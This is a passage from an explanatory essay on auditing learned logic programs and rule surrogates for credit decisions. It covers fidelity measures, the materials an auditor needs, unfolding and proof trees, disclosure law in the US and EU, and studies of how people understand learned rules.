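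These results are hard to believe. Murthy and colleagues ran the two learners on separate tools, and they added an ID column to each table before uploading it to FOLD-SE's website. Some well-known datasets, such as the iris dataset, are sorted by class, so if the tool treated the ID as a feature, a rule could predict the class from the row number. Anyone with the rules could check for this in a minute, which is a good argument for readable rules.

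### Rudin's argument

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that people are too quick to assume that interpretable models must be less accurate. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she discusses COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. A list of three rules about age, sex and previous offences predicts rearrest about as well.

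Her more general argument uses the idea of a Rashomon set, which is the set of models that fit the data almost as well as the best one:

```
R(ε) = { f in F : loss(f) ≤ loss(f*) + ε }
```

F is the class of models being considered, f* is the best model in it, loss measures a model's errors, and ε is the extra loss allowed. The name comes from a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. Rudin argues that real data is usually too limited and noisy to single out one model, so the set is often large. A large set contains many different kinds of model, so at least one is likely to be interpretable.

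Murthy and colleagues' comparison of two FOLD systems on a loan dataset may be an example. FOLD-R++ produced 42 rules, counting exceptions, and was right 80.8% of the time, while FOLD-SE produced a much smaller set of two rules and was right 81.1% of the time. This comparison also used separate tools, so the test applicants may not have been the same.

Rudin's argument is weakest where it infers that a large set of models contains an interpretable one. This is plausible but not guaranteed, and the model still has to be found, which Rudin accepts can take a lot of computation and expertise. On the census data, Perreault and colleagues didn't find a small rule set that matched XGBoost, although this doesn't prove that none exists.

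An interpretable model also doesn't have to be a logic program. In Phua's comparison, the explainable boosting machine had the highest average accuracy, 82.7%, slightly above XGBoost. It mostly adds up a separate curve for each feature, and people can inspect these curves. A lender whose data is a single table with no important relations should probably try a model like this before ILP.

Critics usually reply that Rudin's argument fails for raw inputs such as images, sound and text. A single pixel means almost nothing, so a rule about pixels wouldn't be readable even if it were accurate. Flügel and Mossakowski say that learning ILP rules directly from images would be infeasible. Rudin could accept much of this, because she makes her strongest claims about structured data whose features already have meanings. Her group has also built image classifiers that compare parts of a picture with parts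 of training images. People can follow these comparisons, but a deep network still computes the features behind them. The same is true when a network supplies the predicates for a logic program.

Rudin's argument is stronger for loan decisions, which are based on recorded facts about people. The lender's data is already a list of meaningful features, and the results above don't suggest that a black box would use them much better.

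### Rules that imitate a black box

A lender who keeps the black box might still offer an auditor a set of rules that describe it. These rules are a surrogate. Unlike the rules in the loan program, they don't make decisions, so deleting one changes the description but can't change who gets a loan.

The usual measure of a surrogate S is its fidelity to the black box M, which is the share of cases where they give the same output:

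```
fidelity = (number of cases where S(x) = M(x)) / (number of cases)
```

A surrogate with 95% fidelity can still be wrong about most of the people a network refuses. Suppose the network decides 10,000 applications and refuses 800. The surrogate disagrees with the network in 500 cases. If the network refused all 500, the surrogate is wrong about 62.5% of the refused applicants, who are the people most likely to ask for a reason. A surrogate that approved everyone would have 92% fidelity.

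Fidelity is also different from accuracy, which compares outputs with the true labels. If the black box has error rate e_M and the surrogate has error rate e_S on the same cases, then

```
|e_M − e_S|  ≤  1 − fidelity  ≤  e_M + e_S
```

The lower limit holds because the two classifiers can differ in accuracy only if they disagree on some cases, and the upper limit holds because at least one of them is wrong wherever they disagree.

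*xDNN(ASP)* (2026) describes a method that extracts an answer set program, a type of logic program, from a trained neural network. In one test the network was 96.3% accurate and the extracted program was 94% accurate. By the inequality above, the two could disagree on 2.3% to 9.7% of cases, even though their accuracies are close.

*NEUROLOGIC* (2025) reports accuracy and fidelity separately for several rule extraction methods. On the MB-ER benchmark, its own rules and those of an older learner, C5.0, had nearly the same accuracy (92.8% and 92.7%) but different fidelity (92.7% and 89.3%). Two other methods, ECLAIRE and CGXPLAIN, both had 94.7% fidelity, but one used about 48 rules and the other about six. An auditor could therefore receive two very different descriptions of the same network with the same fidelity.

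ILP can also produce surrogates. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues, 2026) applies it to agents that learned by trial and error. In one task, a network controls a simulated car at a junction and can slow down, keep its speed or accelerate. Veronese and colleagues turned each recorded moment into an example containing facts about the surrounding traffic, the action the network chose, and the other actions, which the program shouldn't derive. An ILP system called ILASP then searched for the shortest program that fitted the examples.

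In the resulting program, the car's speed depends mainly on its distance from crossing vehicles, and the car accelerates only when nothing is in the way. These rules seem sensible, but the researchers' predicates describe only positions, while the network also receives each vehicle's speed and direction. If the network brakes because a distant car is approaching fast, no program built from these predicates can represent that reason.

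Their main measure of agreement, the activation rate, also ignores cases where the program derives an action the agent didn't take. For each action, it measures how often the program derives that action when the agent takes it. A program that always derived "accelerate" would score 100% for accelerating, even if the network braked half the time. The examples used for learning count against such a program, but the activation rate wouldn't show the error.

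In *NeuroRule*, Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen (2026) extract propositional rules by artificial evolution. They train a small network on medical data, replace the true labels with the network's outputs, and repeatedly mutate and recombine rule sets, keeping those that best match these outputs. In some runs they also favour rule sets with fewer conditions. They test the resulting rule sets on patients with mid-range measurements, like those the network was trained on, and on patients with more extreme measurements.

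On one split of the breast cancer data, the network correctly classified 75.9% of the extreme cases, and the short rule sets correctly classified 92.5%. Kodavanti and colleagues present the rules' higher accuracy as a strength, which it is if the rules will replace the network. But the rules fail as an explanation of the network, because the two must disagree on at least 16.6% of those cases. An auditor who read only the rules would think the network was much safer for unusual patients than it was.

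Kodavanti and colleagues also tried learning rules without the original data, by generating random inputs and recording the network's outputs. This would be useful to an auditor who can query a black box but can't see its training data. On another split of the breast cancer data, it lowered the rules' accuracy on ordinary patients from 89.9% to 82.4%. They suggest that the network's outputs are erratic where it had little training data, and that the rules reproduced this pattern.

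When the data is available, learning rules that imitate a network seems to have little advantage over learning rules directly. With 90% of the data in the middle range, short rule sets that imitated the network correctly classified 96.1% of ordinary breast cancer cases, 86.8% of heart disease cases and 71.6% of diabetes cases. Rule sets that the same evolutionary method learned from the true labels scored 95.7%, 86.9% and 70.8%. The network was at most about two points better than either kind of rule set, except on breast cancer, where it was 2.2 points better than the directly learned rules. A lender with results like these could make decisions with the directly learned rules, and the auditor wouldn't need to check whether they match a network.

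## What an auditor must be given

Maya has a modest income and a well-paid guarantor, and she lives in d2. An auditor who receives only the two learned `approve` rules can't work out whether she gets her loan, because the definition of `settled` is in the background knowledge. If the developer replaced the established districts d1 to d4 with d5 to d8, the learned rules would stay the same, but the lender would refuse Maya and approve an otherwise identical applicant from d6.

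So the learned rules are only part of the classifier. Even with the background knowledge, the program can't decide anything until some other code has turned each application into facts. A full audit needs six things:

| Material | What it allows an auditor to establish |
|---|---|
| Learned program | Which combinations of conditions lead to approval |
| Background knowledge | What those conditions mean |
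| Code that turns raw data into facts | Which incomes count as high, and what happens when a record is missing |
| Language bias | Which predicates the learner could have used |
| Training examples | What the learner was trying to predict, and how often the rules get it wrong |
| Learner version and settings | How the learner weighed errors and program size |

The conversion code is easy to overlook because it isn't part of the logic program. Suppose it produces `good_record(A)` when a credit agency reports no missed payments. The agency may have no file on someone who arrived from abroad last year, in which case the code produces no fact. Under the closed-world assumption, the program treats this person the same as someone with a bad record.

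The language bias shows how much the developer left for the learner to decide. No rule in the loan program mentions age, but an auditor can't infer from this whether age predicts repayment if the developer never allowed the learner to use it. An auditor who also has the training examples can remove `settled` from the list of allowed predicates, run the learner again and see how much accuracy the lender would lose.

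The examples also show what the learner was trained to predict. If the positive examples are applicants who repaid their loans, it was trained to predict repayment, but if they are applicants whom loan officers approved in the past, it was trained to reproduce the officers' decisions, including any that were prejudiced.

### Re-running the learner

With all of these materials, an auditor can try to reproduce the learned program. If the same rules come out, the materials are sufficient to produce them, which is good evidence that nobody edited the rules afterwards. But a match doesn't show that the materials are sound. If the developer removed inconvenient examples before learning, the auditor would receive the same reduced set and get the same rules. A match also doesn't show how many other programs the developer learned and discarded before choosing this one.

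A different output doesn't prove tampering either. Aleph's rules can change with the order of the examples, and Popper's choice between equally good programs can change with a new version of its solver. If the search has a time limit, a faster computer can test more candidates and perhaps find a better program.

When a re-run produces a different program, an auditor can narrow down the cause by scoring both programs on the same examples. Equal scores suggest that the learner chose between tied programs. If the lender claims that Popper found the original program by looking for a perfect fit, but the re-run finds a smaller program that also fits every example, something in the lender's account is wrong, because Popper would have found the smaller program first. Aleph offers no such guarantee, so the same result with Aleph would not show that the account is wrong. Lenders can avoid much of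 this uncertainty by keeping the example order, the random seed and the log of the original run.

### Four levels of access

Some auditors will get much less than the full set of materials. Access can be ranked from least to most, with each level including the ones before it:

1. Predictions only: the auditor submits applications, real or invented, and sees the decisions.
2. Predictions with reasons: each decision comes with a reason, such as maya's proof.
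3. The full learned program: the auditor sees every `approve` rule and knows that there is no other way to get a loan.
4. The program with its background knowledge and data: the auditor can trace `settled` back to a list of districts, test applications without the lender's help and re-run the learner.

An auditor can learn less from the learned program alone than from a good reason for a particular decision. The program shows that settled applicants have an advantage, but maya's proof shows that the advantage comes from her district.

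An auditor can study some properties of a model from its predictions alone. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) calls a property testable if any two models that make the same prediction for every input have it to the same degree. Whether an applicant's district can change the decision is testable, but whether a program contains the predicate `settled` is not, because a developer could write the four districts into the `approve` rules without changing any decision.

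Yadav and colleagues study this second kind of property, which they call feature sensitivity. A model is sensitive to a feature if there is at least one responsive pair, meaning two inputs that differ only in that feature and get different predictions. The simplest test is to try random pairs. If a share ε of all pairs are responsive, the chance that n random pairs include none of them is (1 − ε)^n. To keep this chance below δ, the auditor needs about

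```
n = (1/ε) · ln(1/δ)
```

In the loan program, the district matters only for applicants who have a well-paid guarantor and don't qualify through their own income and record. Suppose these are 3% of the auditor's test applicants. Two different districts picked at random have a 53% chance of including exactly one established district, so about 1.6% of pairs are responsive. The auditor then needs about 190 pairs for a 95% chance of finding a responsive one. That many pairs are easy to test, but the number grows as the effect gets rarer, and finding no responsive pair shows only that the effect is probably rare.

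### How much reasons help

Reasons can shorten this search. A decision tree tests the input at each node and follows a branch that depends on the result, so the reason for a prediction is the path through the tree. If the path includes the feature under investigation, Yadav and colleagues' auditor stops and reports that the tree uses it. Otherwise the auditor changes one of the test results on the path, so that the next query follows a different branch. In the worst case, the auditor has to reconstruct the whole tree.

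Their results for other models vary widely. Here V is the number of nodes in the tree and d is the number of features:

| Model | Reason that comes with each prediction | Queries in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Any | None | About (1/ε) · ln(1/δ) pairs |
| Decision tree | The path through the tree | Proportional to V |
| Linear classifier | A region around the input where the prediction stays the same (an anchor) | Grows with d · log(1/ε) |
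| Linear classifier | The closest input that gets a different prediction (a counterfactual) | 1 |

For a linear classifier, such as the small lego network, a single counterfactual is enough because the shortest way to change the prediction is to move each feature in proportion to its weight. If a feature doesn't move, its weight is zero. In the worst case, anchors are no better than having no reasons, because an anchor's region may extend only away from the threshold. But on census data, typical anchors more than halved the number of queries.

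With decision paths, the auditor also needed far fewer queries on average than in the worst case. For a credit-default tree of 1,030 nodes, it took an average of 54 queries to find that the tree used the applicant's sex, compared with 905 for random testing. For a census tree of 1,158 nodes, the averages were 10 and 160. But every tree in this experiment used the feature. To show that a tree doesn't use sex, an auditor has to rule out every branch, so the worst case is a better guide to how many queries that takes. The test can also raise a false alarm, since a tree may split on sex and then make the same prediction on both branches.

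Yadav and colleagues didn't study logic programs, and their guarantee for trees doesn't directly apply to them. Every question on a tree's path has another branch, which the auditor can explore next, but a proof doesn't show which other rules exist. For example, an auditor can't tell from maya's proof that the program also approves people with a high income and a good record, and could read thousands of proofs without seeing a rule that rarely fires.

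All of these results assume that the lender answers truthfully. If the lender answers every query from a model other than the one it uses for decisions, the auditor can't tell from the answers alone, so Yadav and colleagues suggest giving the model to a trusted third party. An auditor with independent records of past decisions can at least compare them with the answers. If 300 randomly chosen decisions all match, the auditor can be 95% confident that the answers differ from the decisions in fewer than 1% of cases.

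Sometimes the predictions an auditor receives are true but the explanations may be false. Yadav and colleagues show that checking anchor explanations can then take more queries than random testing, so the auditor would do better to ignore the anchors.

### True reasons that don't reveal the model

Even an honest lender can give reasons that tell an auditor very little. Zhong, Chen and Rudin (2025), in *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent*, want companies to be able to use readable models without competitors copying them from the explanations. In their setting, a lender refuses an applicant if at least one refusal rule fires. An explanation e is a set of conditions, and it is faithful if it contains every condition of some rule r that fires for the applicant:

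```
r ⊆ e
```

This allows an explanation to include conditions that the rule doesn't contain. Suppose a rule refuses everyone with an income below 5K. The lender could give a refused nineteen-year-old the reason "income below 5K and age at most 20", and this would count as faithful. Zhong and colleagues argue that the lender could split the rule into one for people aged up to 20 and one for everyone older, without changing any decision. The explanation would then be a complete rule of the new program.

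That standard is looser than the one maya's proof meets, since every condition in that proof plays a part in the decision. The applicant might reasonably but wrongly assume that an older person with the same income would get the loan. An auditor who applied Yadav and colleagues' test for trees here could also be misled. The test stops as soon as the feature appears in a reason, so the auditor would report that the model uses age, although age never changes a decision.

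A faithful explanation can also leave out other reasons for a decision. If the applicant is unemployed and another rule refuses unemployed people, the lender only has to give one of the two reasons, with a notice that there may be more. A lender can therefore give true reasons for single decisions without revealing the model. This helps protect its trade secrets, but an auditor shouldn't accept a file of such reasons in place of the program.

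### What the law requires lenders to disclose

In the United States, applicants who are refused credit have a right to specific reasons under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it. Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB)'s official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, the lender must disclose the main reasons and accurately describe the factors it actually considered. It doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and the CFPB considers more than four reasons unlikely to be helpful.

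Suppose the lender refuses noah, who has a well-paid guarantor and a modest income but lives in d7. An employee who reads only the learned rules will see that noah isn't settled and might give "length of residence" as a reason, a phrase the CFPB uses as an example. That reason would be false, because the program considers only his district. The lender needs the background knowledge even to write an accurate notice.

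In 2022, the CFPB issued guidance on credit decisions that rely on complex algorithms. Zhong and colleagues quote Rohit Chopra, then the bureau's director, as saying that applicants keep their right to a specific explanation even when a company doesn't understand its own algorithm. The bureau withdrew the guidance on 12 May 2025, along with a later circular on sample forms for these notices, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* page. The duty to give reasons comes from the Act and Regulation B, not from the guidance.

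A rule that took effect on 21 July 2026 affects what an auditor's findings mean in law. It removed disparate impact from Regulation B, according to *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026), by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. Disparate impact is discrimination through a neutral-looking practice that harms one group more than others. A list of favoured districts might have this effect. It is unclear whether courts will accept the CFPB's interpretation.

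The European Union's AI Act requires more documentation. It classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, including those with readable rules, because it also covers symbolic AI. The high-risk duties were due to apply to lending from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, the new date is 2 August 2028. A private lender that puts its program into use before 2 December 2027 will stay exempt unless it significantly changes the design after that date.

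According to the European Commission's *Annex IV* page, the documentation must include the system's general logic, the key design choices and the reasons for them, the origin and labelling of the training data, software versions, and signed test reports. A developer should probably describe the language bias among the design choices. But an auditor can't re-run a learner on a description of its training data, and an account of the general logic may leave out the list of established districts.

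Anti-discrimination bodies will be able to request this documentation through the authority that supervises the market. The 2026 regulation also allows lenders to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to look for bias, but only in exceptional cases and where strictly necessary. Without such data, an auditor may be unable to measure whether the district list disadvantages an ethnic group.

Applicants have a narrower right. Under the European Commission's *Article 86*, people significantly affected by a high-risk system's decision can ask the lender to explain the system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken". The 2026 regulation postponed the section that classifies systems as high-risk but not this article, so it is unclear whether applicants can rely on the right before December 2027.

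## Tracing each rule to the features it uses

An auditor who has the whole program can trace each rule back to the recorded facts it uses. The auditor draws a graph of which predicates depend on which, marks the base features, replaces every other predicate with its definition, and lists the base features that remain. The auditor can then compare this list with the proofs of some real decisions.

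A dependency graph has an arrow from the head of each rule to every predicate in its body. For the loan program it looks like this:

```
approve ──> income
        ──> good_record
        ──> guarantor
        ──> settled ──> lives_in
                    ──> established
```

`income`, `good_record`, `guarantor` and `lives_in` are base features, because no arrows leave them and their facts come with each application. No arrows leave `established` either, but its facts are four lines that the developer typed, the same for every applicant. An auditor should mark it as a fixed list, because somebody chose its entries.

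It also helps to mark which rules the learner produced. *XAI-LAW* (Dovier, Dreossi and colleagues, 2026) does this in a program that models part of the Italian criminal code. It marks the rules learned from past judgments, so users can tell whether a conclusion relies on a judgment or only on the code. In the loan program, only the two `approve` rules would be marked.

### Unfolding the loan program

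Unfolding replaces a condition in a rule with the body of the rule that defines it. Unfolding `settled` in the guarantor rule gives:

```
approve(A) :- guarantor(A,B), income(B,high),
              lives_in(A,D), established(D).
```

D can match any of the four facts for `established`, so unfolding that predicate turns one rule into four:

```
approve(A) :- guarantor(A,B), income(B,high), lives_in(A,d1).
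approve(A) :- guarantor(A,B), income(B,high), lives_in(A,d2).
approve(A) :- guarantor(A,B), income(B,high), lives_in(A,d3).
approve(A) :- guarantor(A,B), income(B,high), lives_in(A,d4).
```

The rule about high incomes and good records already contains only base features, so the unfolded program has five rules. Dumančić, Guns and Cropper (2020), in *Knowledge Refactoring for Inductive Program Synthesis*, call predicates like `settled` support predicates. Unfolding them doesn't change what the program concludes about the predicates people care about, which here is only `approve`. Here, it also replaces the misleading word "settled" with a district.

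The graph has a single node for `income`, while the unfolded rules also show whose income it is. The final list of features is therefore:

| Base feature | Number of unfolded rules that use it |
|---|---|
| Applicant's income | 1 |
| Applicant's credit record | 1 |
| Applicant's guarantor | 4 |
| Guarantor's income | 4 |
| Applicant's district | 4 |

Variables that appear only in a definition's body need new names before unfolding, because they may clash with variables already in the rule. For example, if the developer had used B instead of D in the definition of `settled`, an auditor who pasted the definition in unchanged would get a rule that requires the guarantor to be a district.

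Different variables can also stand for the same person. The four guarantor rules don't require A and B to be different people, so someone in d2 with a high income and a bad credit record could get a loan by naming herself as guarantor. The code that turns applications into facts may reject such cases, but the auditor has to check whether it does.

Unfolding also helps when the lender sends a revised program. If the old and new versions unfold to the same rules, they make the same decisions, though they may do so even if the unfolded rules differ. In *Scalable Knowledge Refactoring using Constrained Optimisation*, Liu, Cerna and colleagues (2024) compare unfolded forms because no algorithm can decide for every pair of logic programs whether they are equivalent.

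Liu and colleagues' aim is to shrink programs by adding auxiliary rules, and one of their examples shows that a shorter program can be harder to trace. They reduce it from 30 atoms to 22 by inventing this rule:

```
aux3(A,B,C,D,E,F,G) :- p(A), p(B), q(C,D), q(E,F), r(G).
```

No two conditions share a variable, so the definition doesn't show how the things it mentions are related. A reader has to work out the relationships from the order of the seven arguments each time another rule uses `aux3`.

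### Proof trees

A proof tree shows how the program reached one decision. The decision is at the top, the conditions that support it are underneath, and every branch ends in a fact. This is maya's proof as a tree, with the origin of each fact:

```
approve(maya)
├─ guarantor(maya,omar)      from the application
├─ income(omar,high)         from the application
└─ settled(maya)
   ├─ lives_in(maya,d2)      from the application
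   └─ established(d2)        from the developer's list
```

Each proof tree corresponds to one unfolded rule, as *Eliminating Recursion from Monadic Datalog Programs on Trees* (2015) explains. Maya's proof tree corresponds to the rule for d2. An auditor can therefore look for at least one approval for each unfolded rule. If thousands of past decisions include no such approval, the rule either applies very rarely or is impossible to satisfy.

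The unfolded rules also make it easier to explain a refusal, which has no proof tree. In noah's case, the rule about the applicant's own income fails because his isn't high, and the other four fail only because he lives in d7. The lender would have approved him if he had lived in d1, d2, d3 or d4.

Software can print these trees in ordinary language. Dovier and colleagues used xclingo2, which took an average of 0.078 seconds per explanation on thirty test cases. In one example, the printed explanation is that Carlo injured Beatrice because he caused her a skin lesion and intended to harm her. But a person wrote this wording in annotations to the rules, and the software doesn't check that the annotations match the rules. The printed tree also leaves out the step that classes a skin lesion as an illness, although the rule requires it. If the lender's software also left out `established(d2)`,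 maya's tree would not show the list of districts. An auditor should ask for trees that show every condition under its original name.

### Programs that are too large to unfold

Unfolding can greatly increase the number of rules. If a rule has six auxiliary conditions and each has three definitions, the original program has 19 rules, but the unfolded one has 3^6 = 729. Database researchers face the same problem when they unfold queries. In *Query Rewriting and Optimization for Ontological Databases* (2014), keeping the intermediate definitions reduced the number of queries by up to 99.8%, although it increased the number in some cases.

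An auditor can avoid most of this work by following the arrows in the dependency graph to find which base features a rule uses, visiting each definition only once. The auditor can then unfold only the predicates that look suspicious, such as `settled`.

Recursive definitions are harder, because they refer to themselves. Gentili, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Predicate Renaming via Large Language Models*, used Popper to learn when one place can be reached from another. With the variables renamed, the output was:

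```
inv1(A,B) :- road(A,B).
inv1(A,B) :- one_way(A,B).
reachable(A,B) :- inv1(A,B).
reachable(A,B) :- reachable(C,B), inv1(A,C).
```

Unfolding gives two rules for journeys of one step, four for two steps and eight for three steps. A rule containing `reachable` always remains, so unfolding never finishes. The same would happen if the lender accepted guarantors who had guarantors of their own. Recursion appears as a loop in the dependency graph, but the graph still gives a finite list of base features, here `road` and `one_way`. The proof tree for any particular journey is also finite.

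Some recursion is unnecessary. Suppose a developer wants to treat employed people as eligible if a relative is eligible, but forgets the condition that A and B are related:

```
eligible(A) :- income(A,high).
eligible(A) :- employed(A), eligible(B).
```

Unfolding the recursive rule once gives a rule that makes any employed person eligible as long as somebody has a high income. Further unfolding adds only rules that cover the same people or fewer, so the auditor can stop and report the mistake. There is no general test for when it is safe to stop, and according to *Queries with Guarded Negation (full version)* (2012), the problem is undecidable even for very simple classes of programs. *Size Bound-Adorned Datalog* (2026) gives an unfolding algorithm that stops if and only if a finite equivalent exists, but while it is running, the auditor can't tell whether it will stop. It is easier to ask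 the lender for a maximum chain length, such as three guarantors, and unfold up to that limit.

### Conditions that depend on missing facts

Conditions with `not`, which programmers call negation as failure, need a different kind of unfolding. Take the newcomer rule, which approves people who are employed and not settled. The program could prove that someone is settled in four ways, and all four must fail:

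```
approve(A) :- employed(A),
              not lives_in(A,d1), not lives_in(A,d2),
              not lives_in(A,d3), not lives_in(A,d4).
```

So `settled` turns one rule into four, while `not settled` produces one longer rule. The negated case gets more complicated if each definition has several conditions, because a definition fails when any one of its conditions fails. With two definitions of two conditions each, there are 2 × 2 = 4 ways for both to fail, and the auditor needs a rule for each.

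Because the program treats missing facts as false, a missing record can help an applicant when a rule contains a `not`. If the lender loses an employed applicant's address, the newcomer rule approves her wherever she lives, although the guarantor rule would count the missing address against her. So when a proof tree contains a `not`, the auditor has to check the original records to see whether the fact is really false.

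In Dovier and colleagues' legal program, the rule for theft by snatching requires violence against the object and `not person_violence(R,V)`, because violence against the victim would make the crime robbery. If there was violence against the victim but the case file doesn't mention it, the program will classify the crime as theft by snatching.

Loops that pass through a `not` are also worth looking for. For example, one rule might classify an application as standard if it isn't special, and another might classify it as special if it isn't standard. In answer set programming, the kind of logic programming that Dovier and colleagues use, these rules give two valid sets of conclusions, one for each label. If only special applications get loans, the rules alone don't determine the decision, and the auditor has to ask how the lender chooses between the two sets.

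### Naming invented predicates

An auditor can name an invented predicate such as `inv1` by unfolding its definition, running it on some examples to see which ones it covers, and choosing a name that fits both. In the road program, `inv1` holds when a road or a one-way street joins two places, so "directly connected" would be a good name.

An auditor can easily give an invented predicate a name that is too broad. The system in Sha, Shindo and colleagues' *Neural-Symbolic Predicate Invention* learns to recognise patterns of coloured shapes. In one possible solution, it invents a predicate, `inv_pred1`, that holds when two objects in an image are both blue or both red. "Same colour" would be too broad a name because the predicate doesn't cover two green objects. Another invented predicate uses `inv_pred1` and also requires both objects to be circles or both to be squares. Unfolding it gives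 four rules, one for each combination of colour and shape, and none of them includes green.

Large language models can suggest names, but their suggestions need checking. Gentili and colleagues tested seven models, most of them now old. For a predicate meaning "is a divisor of", most suggestions meant "is divisible by", which reverses the arguments. If an auditor made this mistake with `guarantor(A,B)`, they would think the lender rewarded people for guaranteeing other people's loans. On a set of chemistry rules with 24 unnamed predicates, Gentili and colleagues couldn't tell without an expert whether the suggested names were meaningful.

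People make these mistakes as well. Gentili and colleagues asked fourteen people to score proposed names for family relations. Four gave full marks to "ancestor" for a predicate that meant "parent", and another four gave it half marks. Every parent is an ancestor, so a few examples might not reveal the mistake, though one with a grandparent would.

Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ADVENT*, have a language model invent and name each predicate in one step. They then run the predicate on examples and show the model the results so that it can revise the definition. They tested this on nine kinds of poker hand, disguised as trains so that the models wouldn't recognise the game. The system learned the correct rule in 58% of trials without checking, 73% when the model criticised its own work, and 80% when it saw the results of running the predicates. An auditor can also run predicates on examples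 to expose errors that are hard to see in their definitions.

Meaningful names can still be misleading. One learned rule classifies a hand as `one_pair` if two different cards have the same rank. Yu and colleagues drew the negative examples only from lower-ranked hands, so the rule also covers three of a kind and a full house, and `one_pair` here means "at least a pair".

A less obvious problem is that the name `has_consecutive_ranks` is accurate only if the data is complete, which the predicate's definition doesn't check. The predicate requires the highest rank to be exactly four above the lowest and no rank to appear twice. For a complete hand of five cards, this guarantees five ranks in a row. But if the hand is 5, 6, 8, 9, 9 and the data is missing one of the nines, the remaining cards pass both tests and the program reports a straight.

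### When a base feature comes from a neural network

Some base features are outputs of a neural network, such as the one Sha and colleagues use to recognise the colours and shapes in an image. Unfolding a rule stops at features like `color(O1,blue)`, so the trace doesn't show how the black-box network computed them.

Gao, Inoue and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiable Rule Induction from Raw Sequence Inputs*, go further and learn the base features together with the rules. Their system, NeurRL, takes a series of measurements, such as an electrocardiogram (ECG), and cuts it into short overlapping stretches. A network called an autoencoder compresses each stretch into a list of numbers, and a clustering method groups similar lists. Each group becomes a predicate such as `pattern_2`. Another network learns which patterns, in which parts of the recording, predict the class. Gao and colleagues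 then extract rules from this network's largest weights. In simplified notation, one rule for the ECG data is:

```
positive :- pattern_2(X), region_1(X),
            pattern_1(Y), region_2(Y).
```

`region_1` and `region_2` are positions in the recording, which anyone can check. But `pattern_2` means only that the autoencoder places a stretch closest to the centre of a particular group. Gao and colleagues looked at the matching stretches and interpreted the rule as a fall in the signal followed by a rise. This may be right, but it describes examples rather than defining the pattern.

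The rule has a precision of 0.83 and a recall of 0.89. An auditor can't tell from these figures whether its errors come from the combination of conditions or from the patterns themselves, so `pattern_2` has to be tested separately. The auditor could, for example, ask people to mark the falling stretches in new recordings and compare their marks with the predicate's output. The sample should include noisy recordings, because NeurRL assigns every stretch to one of five groups, even a stretch that resembles none of them.

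The auditor also needs to know whether the rules or the network makes the decisions. If a hospital used the network, the rules would be only a surrogate for it. On the ECG data, the rules were 82% accurate and the network was 88% accurate, so they must disagree on at least 6% of recordings. Across thirteen datasets, the rules averaged 84.2% accuracy and the network averaged 89.1%.

If a network decided `good_record(A)` from bank statements, the loan program's list of features should include everything on the statement, since the network could use any of it. Regular donations to a mosque or church could reveal an applicant's religion. An auditor could compare the network's answers with those of trained staff, separately for different groups of applicants, and change one payment at a time to see if the answer changes. The auditor should also ask for the network's scores. If the lender counts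 any score above 0.5 as a good record, scores of 0.51 and 0.99 produce the same fact in a proof tree.

### Features that a rule mentions but doesn't depend on

Tracing shows which features the rules mention, but a feature can appear in a rule without ever changing a decision. Suppose the developer added the other six districts to the `established` list. The guarantor rule would then unfold into ten rules, each mentioning the applicant's district, but an applicant with a well-paid guarantor would get a loan at any address in the city. The trace would still list the district. Finding out that it makes no difference requires a separate test, which can take far more computation than tracing.

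## How well people understand learned rules

After tracing and unfolding a program, an auditor still has to read its rules correctly. Researchers have tested this skill by giving people learned programs, or explanations based on them, and scoring their answers to questions. People who knew logic programming could apply short programs fairly well. But in one experiment, people got worse at a game after studying rules for winning it.

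### Michie's three criteria

In 1988, Donald Michie, a pioneer of machine learning, proposed three criteria for learning systems. Under the weak criterion, a system only has to make better predictions as it gets more data. The strong criterion also requires it to express what it has learned in symbols. The ultra-strong criterion further requires it to teach people what it has expressed, so that they perform better than they would after studying the training examples alone.

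A neural network can meet the weak criterion, and a system like Popper can meet the strong one because its output is a program. But the program alone is not enough to judge whether the system meets the ultra-strong criterion, since that depends on who reads the program.

Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, define a program's comprehensibility as the average accuracy with which people classify new cases after studying it briefly and without looking at it again. Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, use a similar measure to define the explanatory effect of learned rules:

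```
explanatory effect = average accuracy after studying an explanation
                     based on the rules
                   − average accuracy after studying examples alone
```

Learned rules are beneficial if people who study them predict new cases more accurately than people who study only past cases, and harmful if the reverse is true. For example, if people who study the loan rules predict 90% of new decisions correctly and people who study only past decisions predict 70%, the benefit is 20 percentage points. The result applies only to the group tested, so rules that help computer science students might confuse loan officers.

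### Family relations

Muggleton and colleagues first tested what makes a program easy to read. They analysed answers from 78 cognitive science students at the University of Osnabrück who had all taken a Prolog course. Each student saw a family tree and four programs, which defined grandfather, grandparent, great-grandparent and ancestor but named each relation `p`. Some students saw the names `father` and `mother` in the rules, and others saw `q1` and `q2`. For each student, two of the four programs included an extra predicate, `p1`, which meant "parent".

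The students answered seven questions about each program, such as whether `p` held for two particular people. They also had to suggest a name for `p`, either before or after the questions.

| Program | Rules without `p1` | Rules with `p1` | Students who named it correctly | Their average score (out of 7) | Average score of those who named it wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfather | 2 | 3 | 28 | 6.68 | 5.15 |
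| Grandparent | 4 | 3 | 50 | 6.56 | 5.04 |
| Great-grandparent | 8 | 3 | 54 | 6.76 | 5.78 |
| Ancestor | 4 | 4 | 32 | 5.75 | 3.08 |

Students who named a program correctly scored significantly higher on it (p < 0.001 for all four programs). This doesn't show that finding a name helps, because students who already understood a program would also find it easier to name. Students who had to suggest a name before answering the questions did no better than those who suggested one afterwards.

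Students understood the programs better with names like `father` and `mother` than with `q1` and `q2`. The extra predicate had no general benefit. The best evidence of a benefit came from the great-grandparent program, where the predicate replaced eight rules with three. Even there, it seemed to help only students who saw meaningless names and had to name the program last, and the result was not quite significant (p = 0.09).

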